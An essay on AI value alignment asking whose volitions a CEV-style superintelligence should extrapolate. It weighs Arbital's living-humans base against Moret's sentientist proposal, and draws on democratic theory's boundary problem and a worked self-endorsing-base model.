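Arbital concedes that caution and the fear of strange wishes would also justify extrapolating only the project's contributors. Suppose Grace is building the machine and Fred is paying for it. They can care about the welfare of eight billion strangers without extrapolating the strangers' volitions, which might contain "some spectacular horror".

Fred and Grace have lived among humans all their lives, so they can predict what a stranger might want much better than what a mouse might want. The danger of strange wishes is therefore a better reason to exclude mice than strangers. But it still gives Fred and Grace some reason to exclude strangers, and the argument from caution applies equally to both.

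The argument about fairness and agreement therefore has to explain both why Fred and Grace shouldn't extrapolate only their own volition and why they should include only humans instead of a larger group.

### An agreement among people who can refuse

Arbital suggests that people who disagree about what the machine should do might still agree on how it should find out. It compares them to two physicists, Millikan and Nannikan, who disagree about the mass of an electron. Millikan believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan believes it is a million times smaller. Each would object to a machine programmed with the other's figure, and a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ grams would satisfy neither. But they could agree on a machine that weighs evidence and favours simple explanations, especially before it has produced an answer.

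Alice and Bob are in a similar position if each wants the machine to follow their own extrapolated volition. To win Carol's support, Alice must persuade her that Alice's volition is closer to Carol's than Bob's is. Carol may well ask why the machine should not extrapolate her too. Arbital concludes that extrapolating everyone is the obvious thing to agree on. The three can agree on it now and set up checks to make sure Dennis and Evelyn, who will build the machine later, keep to it.

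The physicists have an advantage over Alice and Bob. The physicists accept the method because they think it will find the electron's mass, which does not depend on who takes part in the experiment. Alice and Bob need not believe there is a correct answer for the machine to find. They may accept a shared extrapolation only because each would rather share control than risk losing it.

That gives them a reason to include people who could obstruct the project, but no reason to include other mammals. Arbital says mammals are not sponsoring the project or allowing it to pass, and will not get angry at people who seem to be taking over the world unfairly.

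Arbital's argument from fairness starts with the objection that programmers will be choosing how to combine people's wishes, so any claim to higher justice is sophistry. This is close to the charge of arbitrariness. Arbital replies by asking which choice would make the programmers least like jerks. If they love volcano lairs and have the machine give one to everybody, they are not being selfish, but they are being jerks to people who don't want one. Extrapolating only their friends' volitions would make them jerks to everyone else. Yudkowsky had described his motive the same way in 2004, in a line that Tomasik quotes: "Implementing CEV is just my attempt not to be a jerk."

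"Don't be a jerk" is an outside standard, because the programmers use it to choose the base before they extrapolate anyone. Using bargaining power to decide who is in the base also fixes a test of membership in advance, even though whether a government could stop the project does not depend on the programmers' moral views.

They can defend that test as prudence, without claiming that powerful people deserve a vote more than others. But prudence gives them no reason to include anyone who could never get in their way.

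### The dead, young children and uncontacted tribes

Arbital considers several groups that cannot support or oppose the project. The dead are a hard case because some of them did contribute. The mathematician I. J. Good, for example, wrote about machines that could design better machines. Dead people's extrapolated wishes would also probably be less alien to us than animals' would.

Arbital leaves out the dead, arguing that "the people who are still alive" is a simple boundary that includes everyone in the current political process. If including the physicist Leo Szilard would be fair, a supermajority of extrapolated volitions can add him. Arbital also notes that Szilard, being dead, cannot rebuke the designers for leaving him out.

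It excludes intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe for similar reasons. Many of them might have wishes as alien as a parasitic wasp's, extrapolated humans could add them later, and they are not here to object to being left out.

But Arbital includes very young children, tribes that have never heard of AI, and people preserved by cryonics if anyone can revive them. It says ignoring powerless living people seems much more like being a jerk than ignoring powerless dead ones. These people will also live in the future the machine shapes, their relatives might take offence if it ignored them, and including them keeps the boundary simple.

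Applying the same considerations to chimpanzees gives this comparison:

| Group | Could obstruct the project | Would live in the resulting future | Someone in the base might take offence if they were left out | In the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who know about the project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Young children | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uncontacted tribes | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |
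| The dead | No | No | Probably | No |
| Chimpanzees | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Chimpanzees and young children have the same answers in the first three columns, so those considerations cannot explain why only the children are in the base. Simplicity doesn't either, since "all living great apes" is about as simple a boundary as "all living humans".

A defender could say that it is easier to agree on living humans because they are the more familiar group: people already argue about votes for all humans, but not for apes. However, this supports including children only because adults already believe that children matter. The programmers are probably right to share that belief, but they rely on it before the extrapolation starts. A critic who wants chimpanzees in the base is asking them to make another judgment of the same kind.

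### Equal weight and the people who could start a fight

The reader who had listed rival bases beneath Arbital's article also doubted that bargaining leads to equal weight. The reader argued that if the aim is to stop people from fighting over the machine, the natural solution is to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to defect. Equal weight would instead take a great deal of influence from particular people, including almost every researcher, investor and regulator.

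To show that fairness has no obvious starting point, the reader imagined becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and trying not to be a jerk. The dictator could divide all resources equally among living people or leave everything as it was. People would justifiably object to both, and the reader didn't think there was a simple way to decide which was right.

One possible answer is that a superintelligence would create so much wealth that people would have little left to fight over. The reader accepted this for people who only want to live happy, normal lives, but not for people who care about what the whole world is like.

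Suppose an investor could start a rival project with a 10 per cent chance of controlling the future and a 90 per cent chance of ruining it. If she values her ideal future at 1 and a ruined one at 0, the rival project is worth 0.1 to her. If she mainly wants a long and happy life, a shared future that gives everyone equal weight might be worth 0.95 to her, so she will cooperate. If she wants every planet run according to her moral ideals, the shared future might be worth only 0.05, and she will start the rival project.

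The political theorists Angell and Huseby propose another way to weight votes. In *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, they argue that a person's weight on a decision should depend only on how far it affects her interests. By that standard, a child might get more weight than her great-grandmother on a plan for the next eighty years. A person's weight on one decision would also not depend on her weight on others, whereas Arbital's animal lovers have to give up influence elsewhere to protect animals. The principle is about persons, so designers who adopted it would still need to decide whether a chimpanzee counts as a person.

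Relying on bargaining power may therefore mean giving powerful people extra weight. Defenders of equal weight can appeal to fairness instead, but they have to explain why equal weight is fairer than the alternatives. The reply to the reader's comment pointed to newly added sections on why CEV should include everyone and on what to do about a selfish majority, but expressed doubt that they would satisfy the reader.

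### When most people are selfish

Arbital calls its version of this worry the "selfish bastards" problem. In 2004 Yudkowsky had imagined that 80 per cent of humanity might not care about niceness. Arbital supposes that 90 per cent of people, extrapolated by any reasonable method, would want rights for themselves but would let anyone create artificial people and hurt them. They would enjoy being God-Emperors so much that they could defeat even a determined minority in Bostrom's parliament. The other 10 per cent includes Fred and Grace, as well as Evelyn, who decided not to oppose their project.

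Arbital argues that Fred, Grace and Evelyn would then have no good reason to hand control to everybody. By their own standards, the majority's extrapolated volition would not be a better guide than theirs. Refusing would not betray their supporters, because in this scenario the majority had neither supported nor permitted the project. They also could not appeal to fairness towards the majority without considering fairness towards the artificial people.

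That last point is hard to reconcile with leaving mammals out. The artificial people do not exist yet, so they can't sponsor the project or protest against it, and they are not in the base. Arbital still treats unfairness to them as a reason to deny control to most of humanity. If they can have a claim to fair treatment without any bargaining power, so can chimpanzees.

People may not be this selfish. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argues that even brutal rulers have friends, people they love and an ordinary human sense of beauty, and that only a small minority of people are evil by choice. It attributes most evil to the political pressures on people in power, which might disappear if nobody had to compete for power. This is some reason for optimism about what people would want for each other, but it is weaker evidence about what they would want for artificial people, since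 someone can love his friends and be cruel to those he considers beneath him.

### The contributors' veto

Arbital suggests letting the project's contributors reject a terrible result without letting them redesign it. The procedure would go like this:

1. The machine extrapolates everyone on Earth as if nobody were going to check the result. If any of the modelled people worry about a check, the machine removes that worry. Otherwise they might change their answer to get it approved, and the check would affect the result before anyone had voted.
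2. The machine extrapolates the contributors, weighted by how much they contributed. The weights might reflect what they did, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much of what they could have done they actually did.
3. The contributors' extrapolated volition votes yes or no on the result for everyone. The machine removes any thought that a later option might suit the contributors better, because they are supposed to judge only whether this result is too horrible to allow.
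4. If the vote is yes, the machine carries out the result.
5. If the vote is no, the machine starts again with all living humans and produces a fallback. It discards any part of a person's extrapolated decision-making that, given unchecked power, would neither extrapolate other people nor care about their welfare.
6. The contributors' extrapolated volition votes on the fallback. If it approves, the machine carries out the fallback. If not, the machine shuts down safely and the team reconsiders.

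The contributors can get only the original result, the fallback or a shutdown. Choosing among these three outcomes gives them at most 1.6 bits of influence, the same as Yudkowsky's limit of three attempts. Like the Last Judge, they can refuse a future but cannot specify their own. Arbital defends a final refusal on the principle that "our own power may not be used against us".

Arbital presents the fallback as poetic justice. Suppose Alice demands that the machine include the part of her that would ignore everyone else if it had the power. The contributors can reply that if acting without regard for others is acceptable, they may exclude that part of her without asking, and if it is not, she can hardly complain that they left it out. This reply works well against Alice, but it does not answer Bob, who would never have treated anyone that way and objects because he cares about her.

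The word "others" raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose a man would respect every human even if he had unlimited power, but would happily torture artificial people. If "others" means living humans, he passes the test, and so could the whole selfish majority. The fallback would then fail to solve the problem it was designed for. If "others" includes artificial people, the designers have decided that the welfare of beings outside the base matters, and they will have to say whether "others" also includes chimpanzees.

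The veto also weakens the case for excluding mammals at the start. Arbital asks why designers should not first try a base that includes animals, and move on to humans alone if the contributors veto the result. The contributors could reject a world of mammalian God-Emperors, so the danger of strange wishes would be much smaller. Some danger would remain, because the contributors are meant to reject only horrible results and might approve one that was merely worse for everybody. Arbital again answers that mammals do not sponsor the project and cannot threaten to oppose it.

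### Cederborg's objection to the random dictator

Arbital's assurance to animal lovers depends on Bostrom's parliament. It therefore also depends on fixing the flaw that Cederborg found in the random draw for dictator. In his 2023 note, Yudkowsky stresses that the participants who would create hell must really want it, not just threaten it to get a better deal.

To generalise the earlier calculation, let *p* be the share of participants who want to create hell, and let hell be *h* times as bad as heaven is good. The draw is then worth (1 − *p*) − *ph* to everyone else, which is negative when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *h*). This threshold is slightly under 1 per cent of participants if *h* is 100, and about 0.1 per cent if *h* is 1,000.

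The size of the base can therefore matter even if its members are typical of humanity. Suppose 0.5 per cent of all people want to create hell and *h* is 100. With everyone in the base, the draw is worth about +0.5 to an ordinary participant, so the threat fails. If designers instead choose 100 people by lottery, there is about a 39 per cent chance that at least one of them wants to create hell, and even one would make the draw's value negative. This favours a large base over a small random one, but it does not settle which species should be included.

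The designers could choose a different fallback for failed bargaining, such as having the machine do nothing. Ordinary participants could then refuse the extortion without risking hell. But if everyone had to agree, a single person could block a bargain that would help all the others. The fallback affects what each side can demand, so designers have to choose it as carefully as they choose who is included.

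The contributors' veto might not help. Suppose the machine combined the contributors' wishes in the same parliament, with each contributor's weight determining their chance of becoming dictator. One rich funder with 1 per cent of the weight and a sincere wish for hell could then extort the others into approving a result they hated. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot the flaw Cederborg had found, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

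## 2017 to 2026: the case that membership cannot be left to the extrapolation

Arbital's reasons for starting from living humans would be unnecessary if the machine could work out for itself who counts. Seth Baum argued in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that it can't do this until its designers have first answered the question themselves. A journal accepted the paper in 2017, and Moret later drew on it to argue that CEV should include other animals and digital minds.

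Baum treats CEV as a form of *social choice*, the economists' name for procedures that turn individuals' views into a group decision. Every such procedure needs a rule for who has standing, a way to measure what each member wants, and a way to combine the results. One of his examples is a self-driving car that learns how fast to go from its riders. Driving fast saves them time but pollutes the air for everyone else, and only the riders have standing. Studying the riders more closely won't correct this unless they happen to care about the people breathing the fumes.

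### Choices about measuring and combining

Baum cites a review of 41 studies that measured how much less people value a gain because it comes later. The yearly discount rates ranged from −6 per cent to infinity. At −6 per cent, a gain of 100 in ten years is worth about 186 today, and at an infinite rate it is worth nothing. Some of the variation arose because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but Baum attributes much of it to their methods. Designers who wanted a machine to weigh the future as people do could therefore build very different machines depending on which study they used.

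Extrapolation is meant to remove some of this inconsistency, but Baum doubts that more reflection always helps. The philosopher David Benatar thought carefully about the harm of being born and concluded that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum suspects that Benatar's views were better before he took up moral philosophy. Benatar would presumably disagree, so Baum is relying on a standard of his own. But designers would also need a standard to decide how far to trust reflection.

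Combining people's views can be hard even when each view is clear. Suppose three equally large groups of extrapolated people disagree about whom to include:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Humans only | Add great apes | Add all mammals |
| Y | Add great apes | Add all mammals | Humans only |
| Z | Add all mammals | Humans only | Add great apes |

Group Z thinks that favouring apes over other mammals is worse than leaving them all out. Two of the three groups therefore prefer humans only to adding apes, two prefer adding apes to adding all mammals, and two prefer adding all mammals to humans only. Baum uses letters for the options when describing this pattern, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Which mammals are included would depend on the order in which the designers have the machine compare the options. If it compares humans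 only with adding apes and then compares the winner with adding all mammals, all mammals are included. If it starts with adding apes against adding all mammals and then compares the winner with humans only, only humans are included.

### How women got the vote

Baum concedes that a social choice procedure can reconsider its own membership. He adds that the original set-up determines how it does so, and compares this to the question of "who gets to vote on who gets to vote". Women in the United States and other countries, for example, first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

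Baum's argument refutes the claim that CEV spares designers the choice of who counts, but Yudkowsky had never claimed that. It does not refute the more modest claim that the people in the base can correct the designers' first choice. Baum's example even supports this claim, because men did eventually correct their own first choice.

But unlike chimpanzees, women could make speeches, organise and argue with the men who had votes. The people with votes can also sometimes prevent the excluded beings from ever existing. Baum imagines that extrapolated humanity prefers to remain human and decides never to create "posthumans", people radically enhanced by technology. If posthumans had been in the base, their wish to exist would have counted against that decision. Without them, perhaps nobody will ever regret the decision or propose to change it.

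Baum considers three reasons for using social choice. One is that some designers would rather not make ethical decisions themselves. He argues that this reason fails completely, because designers can't avoid making them. Another is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. This reason survives in a weaker form, since social choice may reduce how much designers impose on others. The third is that a crowd will decide better than an individual. This reason needs a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd, or it means only that the crowd's views produce good results according to the crowd.

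He concludes that the difference between social choice and an ethical view chosen in advance may be insignificant. A machine with a fixed rule to protect future people might act just like one that gives them standing. That is true of many single decisions, but it leaves out self-revision. If designers write in the wrong fixed rule, nobody's extrapolated volition can change it, whereas members of a badly chosen base may be able to change the base.

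Gabriel (2020) made a related argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* about machines that learn values from examples. A designer might have a machine imitate a moral expert, infer what people care about from their behaviour, or run many simulated agents and keep the most moral. These methods avoid writing moral principles into the machine, but someone still has to decide who the expert is, whether the data should include sociopaths' behaviour, and what makes one agent more moral than another. Moret quotes Gabriel's conclusion that "there is no way to 'bracket out' normative questions altogether".

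Gabriel also doubts that engineers can build the machine first and load any values they like later. Engineers usually train an artificial agent by rewarding it for maximising a quantity, which suits a theory such as utilitarianism better than a theory of rights that nobody may trade away. If he is right, designers could leave the choice of values to the extrapolation and still influence it through their engineering. For example, extrapolated people might want their successor procedure to respect rights, but find that the machine represents rights badly.

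None of this shows that the designers' choice must be arbitrary. Gabriel thinks they should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. They would still have to give reasons for including some beings and not others.

### Extrapolating only men

In 2023 Moret set another imaginary proposal beside the machine that extrapolates only its laboratory's chief executive. This one, *men-CEV*, extrapolates only men. His argument goes as follows:

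1. Under men-CEV, the machine would take account of women only as far as men cared about them after ideal reflection.
2. Extrapolated men might come to care about women as much as about themselves.
3. If we could have ordinary CEV instead, we would still reject men-CEV, because there is too great a chance that they wouldn't.
4. Ordinary CEV puts sentient non-humans in the position that men-CEV puts women in.
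5. The hope that extrapolated humans would come to care about non-humans is therefore not a good enough reason to leave them out, unless some relevant difference separates the two cases.

The argument requires only that there is a real risk of men-CEV turning out badly and that a better option is available. It therefore also answers a defender who says that extrapolated men would give women a vote if women ought to have one. We would not ask women to accept that assurance, however sincerely the men offered it.

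Moret thinks leaving out animals is more dangerous than leaving out women. People tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and nearly every man has loved some woman, while few people have loved a squid. He adds that humans have caused an immense number of animals terrible suffering for the sake of taste, and asks us to imagine a world in which men had farmed the rest of humanity in the same way and in proportional numbers. We would trust men-CEV far less in that world, and he argues that we should trust human-only CEV less for the same reason.

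The record is fair evidence, although the people in it have not been extrapolated. Many know little about farms, and a superintelligence could presumably supply meat without animals. Arbital assumed that people would gain little from cruelty once the machine had met their needs. But factory farming suggests that a small gain can be enough when the victims can't object.

### Suffering on an astronomical scale

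Moret's main worry is *s-risks*, events that would cause far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. People who love nature might spread wild animals to other planets. Microbes on a badly cleaned spacecraft might have the same result by accident, after a very long time. The machine might run subprograms that can suffer, or simulate human history and wild nature in such detail that the simulated creatures feel pain. Some people might order such simulations for entertainment.

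He gives three reasons why animals and digital minds are likelier victims of this than humans left out of the base:

- *Copying is cheap.* Making another digital mind probably takes far fewer resources than raising another human.
- *Their suffering can continue unattended.* Wild animals keep reproducing whether or not anyone intervenes. Suffering humans would try to seize control of whatever was hurting them, improve their lives or stop having children, so somebody would have to keep preventing them.
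- *Their suffering is harder to recognise.* A human can usually tell others that she is in pain. Someone running a strange digital mind may not know whether it feels anything, and may carry on anyway.

These are plausible reasons to think that non-humans face more danger, but Moret doesn't estimate how much more. He calls the chance "non-negligible" and argues that the outcome would be so bad that even a fairly small chance matters. By the same reasoning, small chances of disaster under the alternative also matter, and he does find some.

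### A base that includes every sentient being

Moret proposes *sentientist coherent extrapolated volition* (SCEV), which would extrapolate the volition of all present and future sentient beings. It would include anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. He argues that uncertainty about whether a crab can suffer is a reason to include it, because some chance of harming it is worse than none. The machine would model the crab with greater knowledge and intelligence, as it would a human, without changing the crab itself. Moret admits that nobody knows what a squirrel modelled this way would want.

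Beings that don't exist yet are harder to include. Suppose designers told the machine to satisfy whoever would exist after it acted. If 10 billion people had wishes that were hard to satisfy, it could create 10 trillion digital minds that wanted only for seven to remain an odd number. It would then have satisfied 99.9 per cent of everyone, whatever happened to the people. Moret avoids this by having the machine consult only the beings that exist when it makes each decision. Those beings decide which new minds to create, and each new mind joins the base once it exists.

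Under this rule the machine cannot add members to the base for its own convenience, but a group of members still could. If 51 members out of 100 create 1,000 minds that share all their wishes, the other 49 may never win another vote. Moret expects extrapolated members to foresee and avoid such results, which is reasonable when the result would be bad for all of them, but the 51 might want this one. Baum had described the same danger with copies of an AI. Denying the copies votes because they are numerous would be like apartheid, when South Africa's white minority denied votes to the black majority, but granting them votes could let them control everything.

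A base of living humans is also open to manipulation. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) warned that people could change a society's values to change what an AI learns from it. According to GCRI's summary of the same title, they could also change who is in the society, through fertility policy or genocide. If CEV counts everyone alive on the day it starts, a government could sway the result by killing its opponents and paying its supporters to have children. Anyone who thinks those deaths shouldn't change the result has a reason to include some of the dead, whom Arbital left out.

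Moret's base also needs weights, because insects greatly outnumber humans, but he does not say how much a crab should count. A designer could give a crab less weight than a human because it is less likely to be sentient, because its wishes are simpler or because there are so many crabs. These reasons would produce different weights, and people who already have votes would probably favour whichever reason reduced their own influence least.

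### Moret's answers to three objections

Some animals like to kill, so including them in the extrapolation base might give the machine violent goals. Moret replies that the victims would be in the base too, and that wanting to escape extreme suffering is probably the strongest desire any sentient being can have. This is a good answer to Arbital's example of animals that become God-Emperors over other animals, because the suffering animals would gain votes as soon as they existed. But it works only if the combining rule responds to how strongly beings want things. If the rule gave every being an equal vote regardless of how strongly it wanted something, many contented predators could outvote a few victims.

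Another objection is that SCEV would be undemocratic because most people would vote against giving animals votes. Moret answers that this assumes only humans have a claim to be heard, when everyone affected by the machine has one. He responds similarly to Arbital's advice not to be a jerk, arguing that if it would be unfair to exclude powerless humans, it is also unfair to exclude powerless animals, even though it may not feel unfair. Designers in earlier eras who relied on what felt acceptable would have excluded many powerless humans. Moret also points out that excluding animals matters only if it is likely to change what the machine does, so a defender can't treat the exclusion as important and also assure animal lovers that animals would do just as well without votes.

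Another objection applies to both CEV and SCEV. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2022 that CEV would in effect replace humanity with an enhanced version of itself, since people today would not accept the values of their distant successors. Moret replies that the machine enhances only models of people, not the people themselves. This answers the fear of literal replacement, but it doesn't help someone who survives in a world run by values she can't accept, which was the problem with Galaxy Joe's mirrors.

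Moret doesn't recommend SCEV outright because he has serious practical reservations. A machine designed to value digital minds might create many of them and fail to detect their suffering. A mistake might also reverse its goal, so that it maximised the opposite of what every sentient being wants. These accidents would be less terrible with a machine designed to value fewer beings. Trying to impose SCEV on people who strongly prefer CEV could also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off. He therefore concludes only that designers would have strong reason to choose SCEV if they were free to choose and could implement it successfully.

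### A list of the people who must cooperate

The most direct reply to Moret's analogy comes from a forum debate about a similar idea. *Moral Alignment*, a recent LessWrong post, describes Ronen Bar's proposal that AI should be good for all sentient beings. The writer had always assumed that animals would do well because humans care about them, but worried that an AI guided by human concern might ignore factory farms and the suffering of shrimp because many people do.

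One reader agreed that a human-only CEV didn't seem quite just. The reader imagined a society in which humans made up only a quarter of the thinking, feeling beings, and thought it would be wrong for the other three quarters to count only because humans cared about them. Another reader replied that this argument confused morality with game theory.

Like Arbital's story of Alice and Bob, the reply starts with people who share control because none of them can safely take it alone. The base lists the people who have to share and doesn't rank anyone's moral importance. Animals are left out only because nobody needs their agreement. At least one human in the base will very probably care about animals and use her share of influence to help them. According to a footnote, the list might include powerful AI systems if humans have to cooperate with them.

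This is clearer than Arbital's version because it does not imply that leaving animals out is morally correct. It also identifies a real difference between animals and women, which a reply to Moret's analogy requires. Women would resist men-CEV, and a project that provoked half of humanity would probably fail.

But we would still object to men-CEV if women were powerless to resist it. Most people would think it worse, since the women would have no other protection. The need to cooperate explains why a selfish team of men would include women, but it leaves out the reason everybody else would give.

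Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish *social* aggregation, which combines the views of different people, from *moral* aggregation, which combines the values at stake in a decision. The distinction helps explain why the two sides fail to address each other's arguments. The cooperation reply treats choosing the base as social aggregation only. Moret chooses the base's members on moral grounds, because their interests are at stake, and a chimpanzee has interests even though it has no opinion about how to run a superintelligence.

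The readers also disagreed, as Arbital's readers had, about whether bargaining leads to equal votes for humans. One knew of no bargaining problem that people had solved by giving everyone in the world equal weight. The defender answered that one vote for each living human is the option people are most likely to settle on, and that arguing over details could set off a race to build the machine first. Another reader said that if vegans insist on including animals, Mormons on including God and ancestor worshippers on including the dead, nobody will agree to anything and the powerful will win.

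That is a sensible reason for weak people to support a simple rule, but it concerns what humans can agree on, so it gives a critic no reason to think the rule is fair to animals. The defender was content to leave the question of fairness to animals to a superintelligence running CEV. The reader who had raised it thought this might be too late, because the superintelligence would consult only humans.

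### Beings with no bargaining power

The cooperation reply also gives weak grounds for including some humans. Arbital had already included young children and uncontacted tribes, who can't obstruct anything, and ordinary adults may one day be in the same position. Another participant in the debate argued that governments share power with citizens partly because they need citizens' work, and that nothing guarantees this need will last. If machines did all the work and fighting, most people could neither help nor hinder a project, and the number whose cooperation was needed might shrink to a few hundred. A defender can answer that people should make a binding agreement now, while they still have power. Such an agreement would protect people alive today, but not beings that never had any power to trade.

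Those beings would depend on members who care about them, and that care would protect some better than others. Suppose the future consists of 1,000 equal estates, and each owner does as she likes with hers. If ten owners love chimpanzees, they can turn their estates into forest, and every living chimpanzee may have a good life. One generous owner might be enough. But suppose another ten owners run simulations full of suffering minds. The first ten can't stop them by changing how they use their own estates. They need a rule that applies on other people's estates, or enough wealth to pay the other owners to stop. Payment would work if those owners cared little about their simulations, though it might also encourage others to start some.

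So the assurance that at least one human will care is reasonable for animals that only need somewhere to live. It is much weaker for the digital minds in Moret's examples, because people who don't care about them could create them anywhere.

A rule based on power would also treat digital minds perversely, since it could include an AI able to wreck the project but would exclude a simulated mind that could do nothing but suffer. A commenter on *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post online by February 2026 that proposes an alternative to CEV, rejects alliances with AI because they don't scale to superintelligences. The commenter also calls it a category error to give AIs moral weight, since designers can select them to be helpful and self-sacrificing. Such selection might produce an AI that never asks for a vote, but that wouldn't show that the AI couldn't suffer, and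 selecting it not to complain would make any suffering harder to detect.

Other writers have looked for a boundary that depends less on power. *AI, Alignment, and Ethics*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, makes a moral case for what it calls "evolved-sapience-chauvinism". The name suggests favouring beings that are sapient and evolved, which would exclude designed AIs however powerful they became. The series regretfully leaves out other sentient animals for now because it considers them incredibly hard to include, and it recommends a more pragmatic approach to their rights. That difficulty is an honest reason to delay including the animals, but it doesn't show that they have a weaker claim to be included.

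### Protection without a vote

Two works from 2026 move away from the search for a single correct set of values. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (April 2026) treated value alignment as a class of structural problems. A *principal* is a person or group on whose behalf an AI acts. If alignment is relative to principals, as the title suggests, a machine could be well aligned with humanity and badly aligned with chimpanzees. Calling it "aligned" without saying with whom would hide the disagreement.

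In August 2026, *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* proposed that a machine should act within a constitution rather than pursue a final account of the good or obey a particular principal unconditionally. The constitution would preserve the people and institutions needed for moral philosophy to keep developing, and would guarantee a minimum level of welfare for existing *moral patients*, meaning beings whose interests matter morally.

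A guaranteed minimum could protect a chimpanzee without anyone having to guess what a superintelligent chimpanzee would want. It would also apply on every estate, including those whose owners don't care. The chimpanzee would have no vote, so it couldn't outvote anybody or impose strange wishes on them. This answers much of Moret's worry with fewer drawbacks than SCEV, and avoids many of the dangers of including mammals that are described on Arbital.

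The guaranteed minimum is also an outside standard of the kind that Yudkowsky refused to give Christian Rovner. Designers would have to decide which beings are moral patients and how well each must live, and they could get both wrong. If later people could repeal the minimum, its protection would again depend on their goodwill, and if they couldn't, the designers' mistakes would be permanent. If "existing" moral patients means only those alive on the first day, the guarantee would protect today's chimpanzees but not a digital mind created the following week.

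## When a group can settle its own membership: a worked model

If the extrapolation decides who belongs to the base, a group is choosing its own members. People cannot vote on who may vote until somebody has picked the voters, a difficulty political theorists described before anyone proposed CEV. F. G. Whelan named it the *boundary problem* in 1983. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, quotes Whelan's conclusion that democracy is a method for groups that already exist, so it cannot settle who should be in them.

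Arrhenius gives the example of Northern Ireland. A referendum there, or one across the whole United Kingdom, might approve the union with Britain. An Irish nationalist would reject either result because she thinks the border is a kind of gerrymandering. She and a unionist may both be dedicated democrats. They could hold another referendum to choose the electorate, but that one would need an electorate too. CEV's designers face the same problem when they choose whose volition to extrapolate.

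### Counting everyone a decision affects

Many democratic theorists answer with the *all-affected principle*, under which everyone a decision relevantly affects should have influence over it. In Arrhenius's example, Icelanders have no stake in what schools in Waco, Texas, teach, but they do have a stake in the teachers' hair spray if it destroys the ozone layer.

He also imagines the United States holding a referendum on where to test a nuclear weapon. Fallout from a test over Nevada would harm Americans, while fallout from one near the border would blow into Mexico. Most Americans vote for the border. If each country's residents are the right electorate, nobody can call this result undemocratic. Chimpanzees left out of a human base are in much the same position as the Mexicans, although some of the people in the base love chimpanzees.

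Arrhenius suggests that you have some influence over a choice between A and B if, for some possible set of preferences among the people involved, the group chooses A exactly when you prefer A. A chimpanzee outside the base fails this test even if its friends inside would vote for whatever it wanted.

Goodin (2007) argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* that it is incoherent to give votes to the people a decision *actually* affects, because who they are depends on what the group decides. Suppose a council may build a road through a village or do nothing. Building the road affects the villagers, while doing nothing arguably affects nobody. The council would have to know its decision before it knew who should make it, and different voters might decide differently.

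Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, would therefore include everyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect. He accepts that this gives nearly everyone on Earth a vote on everything. Whelan worried that the principle would require a new electorate for each decision, which Goodin's version avoids. Goodin also thinks that including people who have no stake does no harm, because they will vote at random.

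That is true only on average. Suppose 1,000 people with a stake favour a plan by 520 to 480, and a million people with no stake vote by tossing coins. The coin-tossers will overturn the majority of 40 about 48 per cent of the time. CEV could avoid this by weighting wishes by their strength, since someone with no stake would have a weak wish or none.

A superintelligence could probably affect every being that has interests, so Goodin's principle would give a base close to the one Moret proposed. But being affected may not be enough to entitle someone to a vote. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that if four men propose to a woman, her answer affects them all, yet none of them should have a vote on whom she marries.

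The main rival in the literature, according to *Who Should Decide?* (2024), is the *all-subjected principle*, which gives votes to the people whom the laws bind. Arrhenius had thought this too narrow, because Swedish law on the nuclear plants across the water from Copenhagen does not bind the Danes. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) looked for the most credible account of being subject to a law and still found problems with it. Whether the principle includes chimpanzees depends heavily on that account, because nobody addresses laws to chimpanzees or infants, though a fence can confine both.

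Arrhenius answers Whelan by treating the all-affected principle as an ideal for judging electorates instead of a procedure for choosing them. Democrats can then say, without holding another vote, that the nuclear referendum had the wrong voters. Designers could likewise use the principle as an outside standard for judging a starting base.

### A base that would choose itself

Let *B* be an extrapolation base, and let *F(B)* be the base that the members of *B* would choose once extrapolated. *F* also depends on how the machine extrapolates people and combines their wishes. The machine starts with some base and repeatedly replaces *B* with *F(B)* until the base stops changing. The final base is a *self-endorsing end point*, where *F(B) = B*.

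A base still needs some other justification even if it is self-endorsing, meaning that none of its members, at their wisest, would change it. A base containing only Dennis is self-endorsing, because he would leave himself in sole charge. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2004 that there might be several stable results.

This example uses invented numbers. There are 100 people and 20 chimpanzees. After extrapolation, 60 of the people are *open*, meaning they would admit all the people and chimpanzees. The other 40 are *closed*, meaning they would keep whatever membership already exists. A majority of current members decides, and any chimpanzees among them abstain.

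| Starting base | Open members | Closed members | Final base |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 people | 60 | 40 | 120 |
| 10 contributors, most of them closed | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 10 contributors, most of them open | 6 | 4 | 120 |

Once the base has 120 members, nobody wants to change it. The open people have what they wanted, and the closed people would keep whatever membership already existed. The base of ten with seven closed members is just as stable. Both bases pass the test of self-endorsement, so the test gives no reason to prefer either one.

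There are far more than two such bases. Any group drawn entirely from the 40 closed people is self-endorsing, and there are about 1.1 trillion such groups.

The outcome depends less on the starting group's size than on who is in it. One open person acting alone would admit everybody. If designers chose ten of the 100 people by lottery, the open ones would have a majority about 64 per cent of the time, and otherwise the base would stay at ten. But any starting group of 81 or more people must end at 120, because at most 40 of them can be closed and the rest form an open majority.

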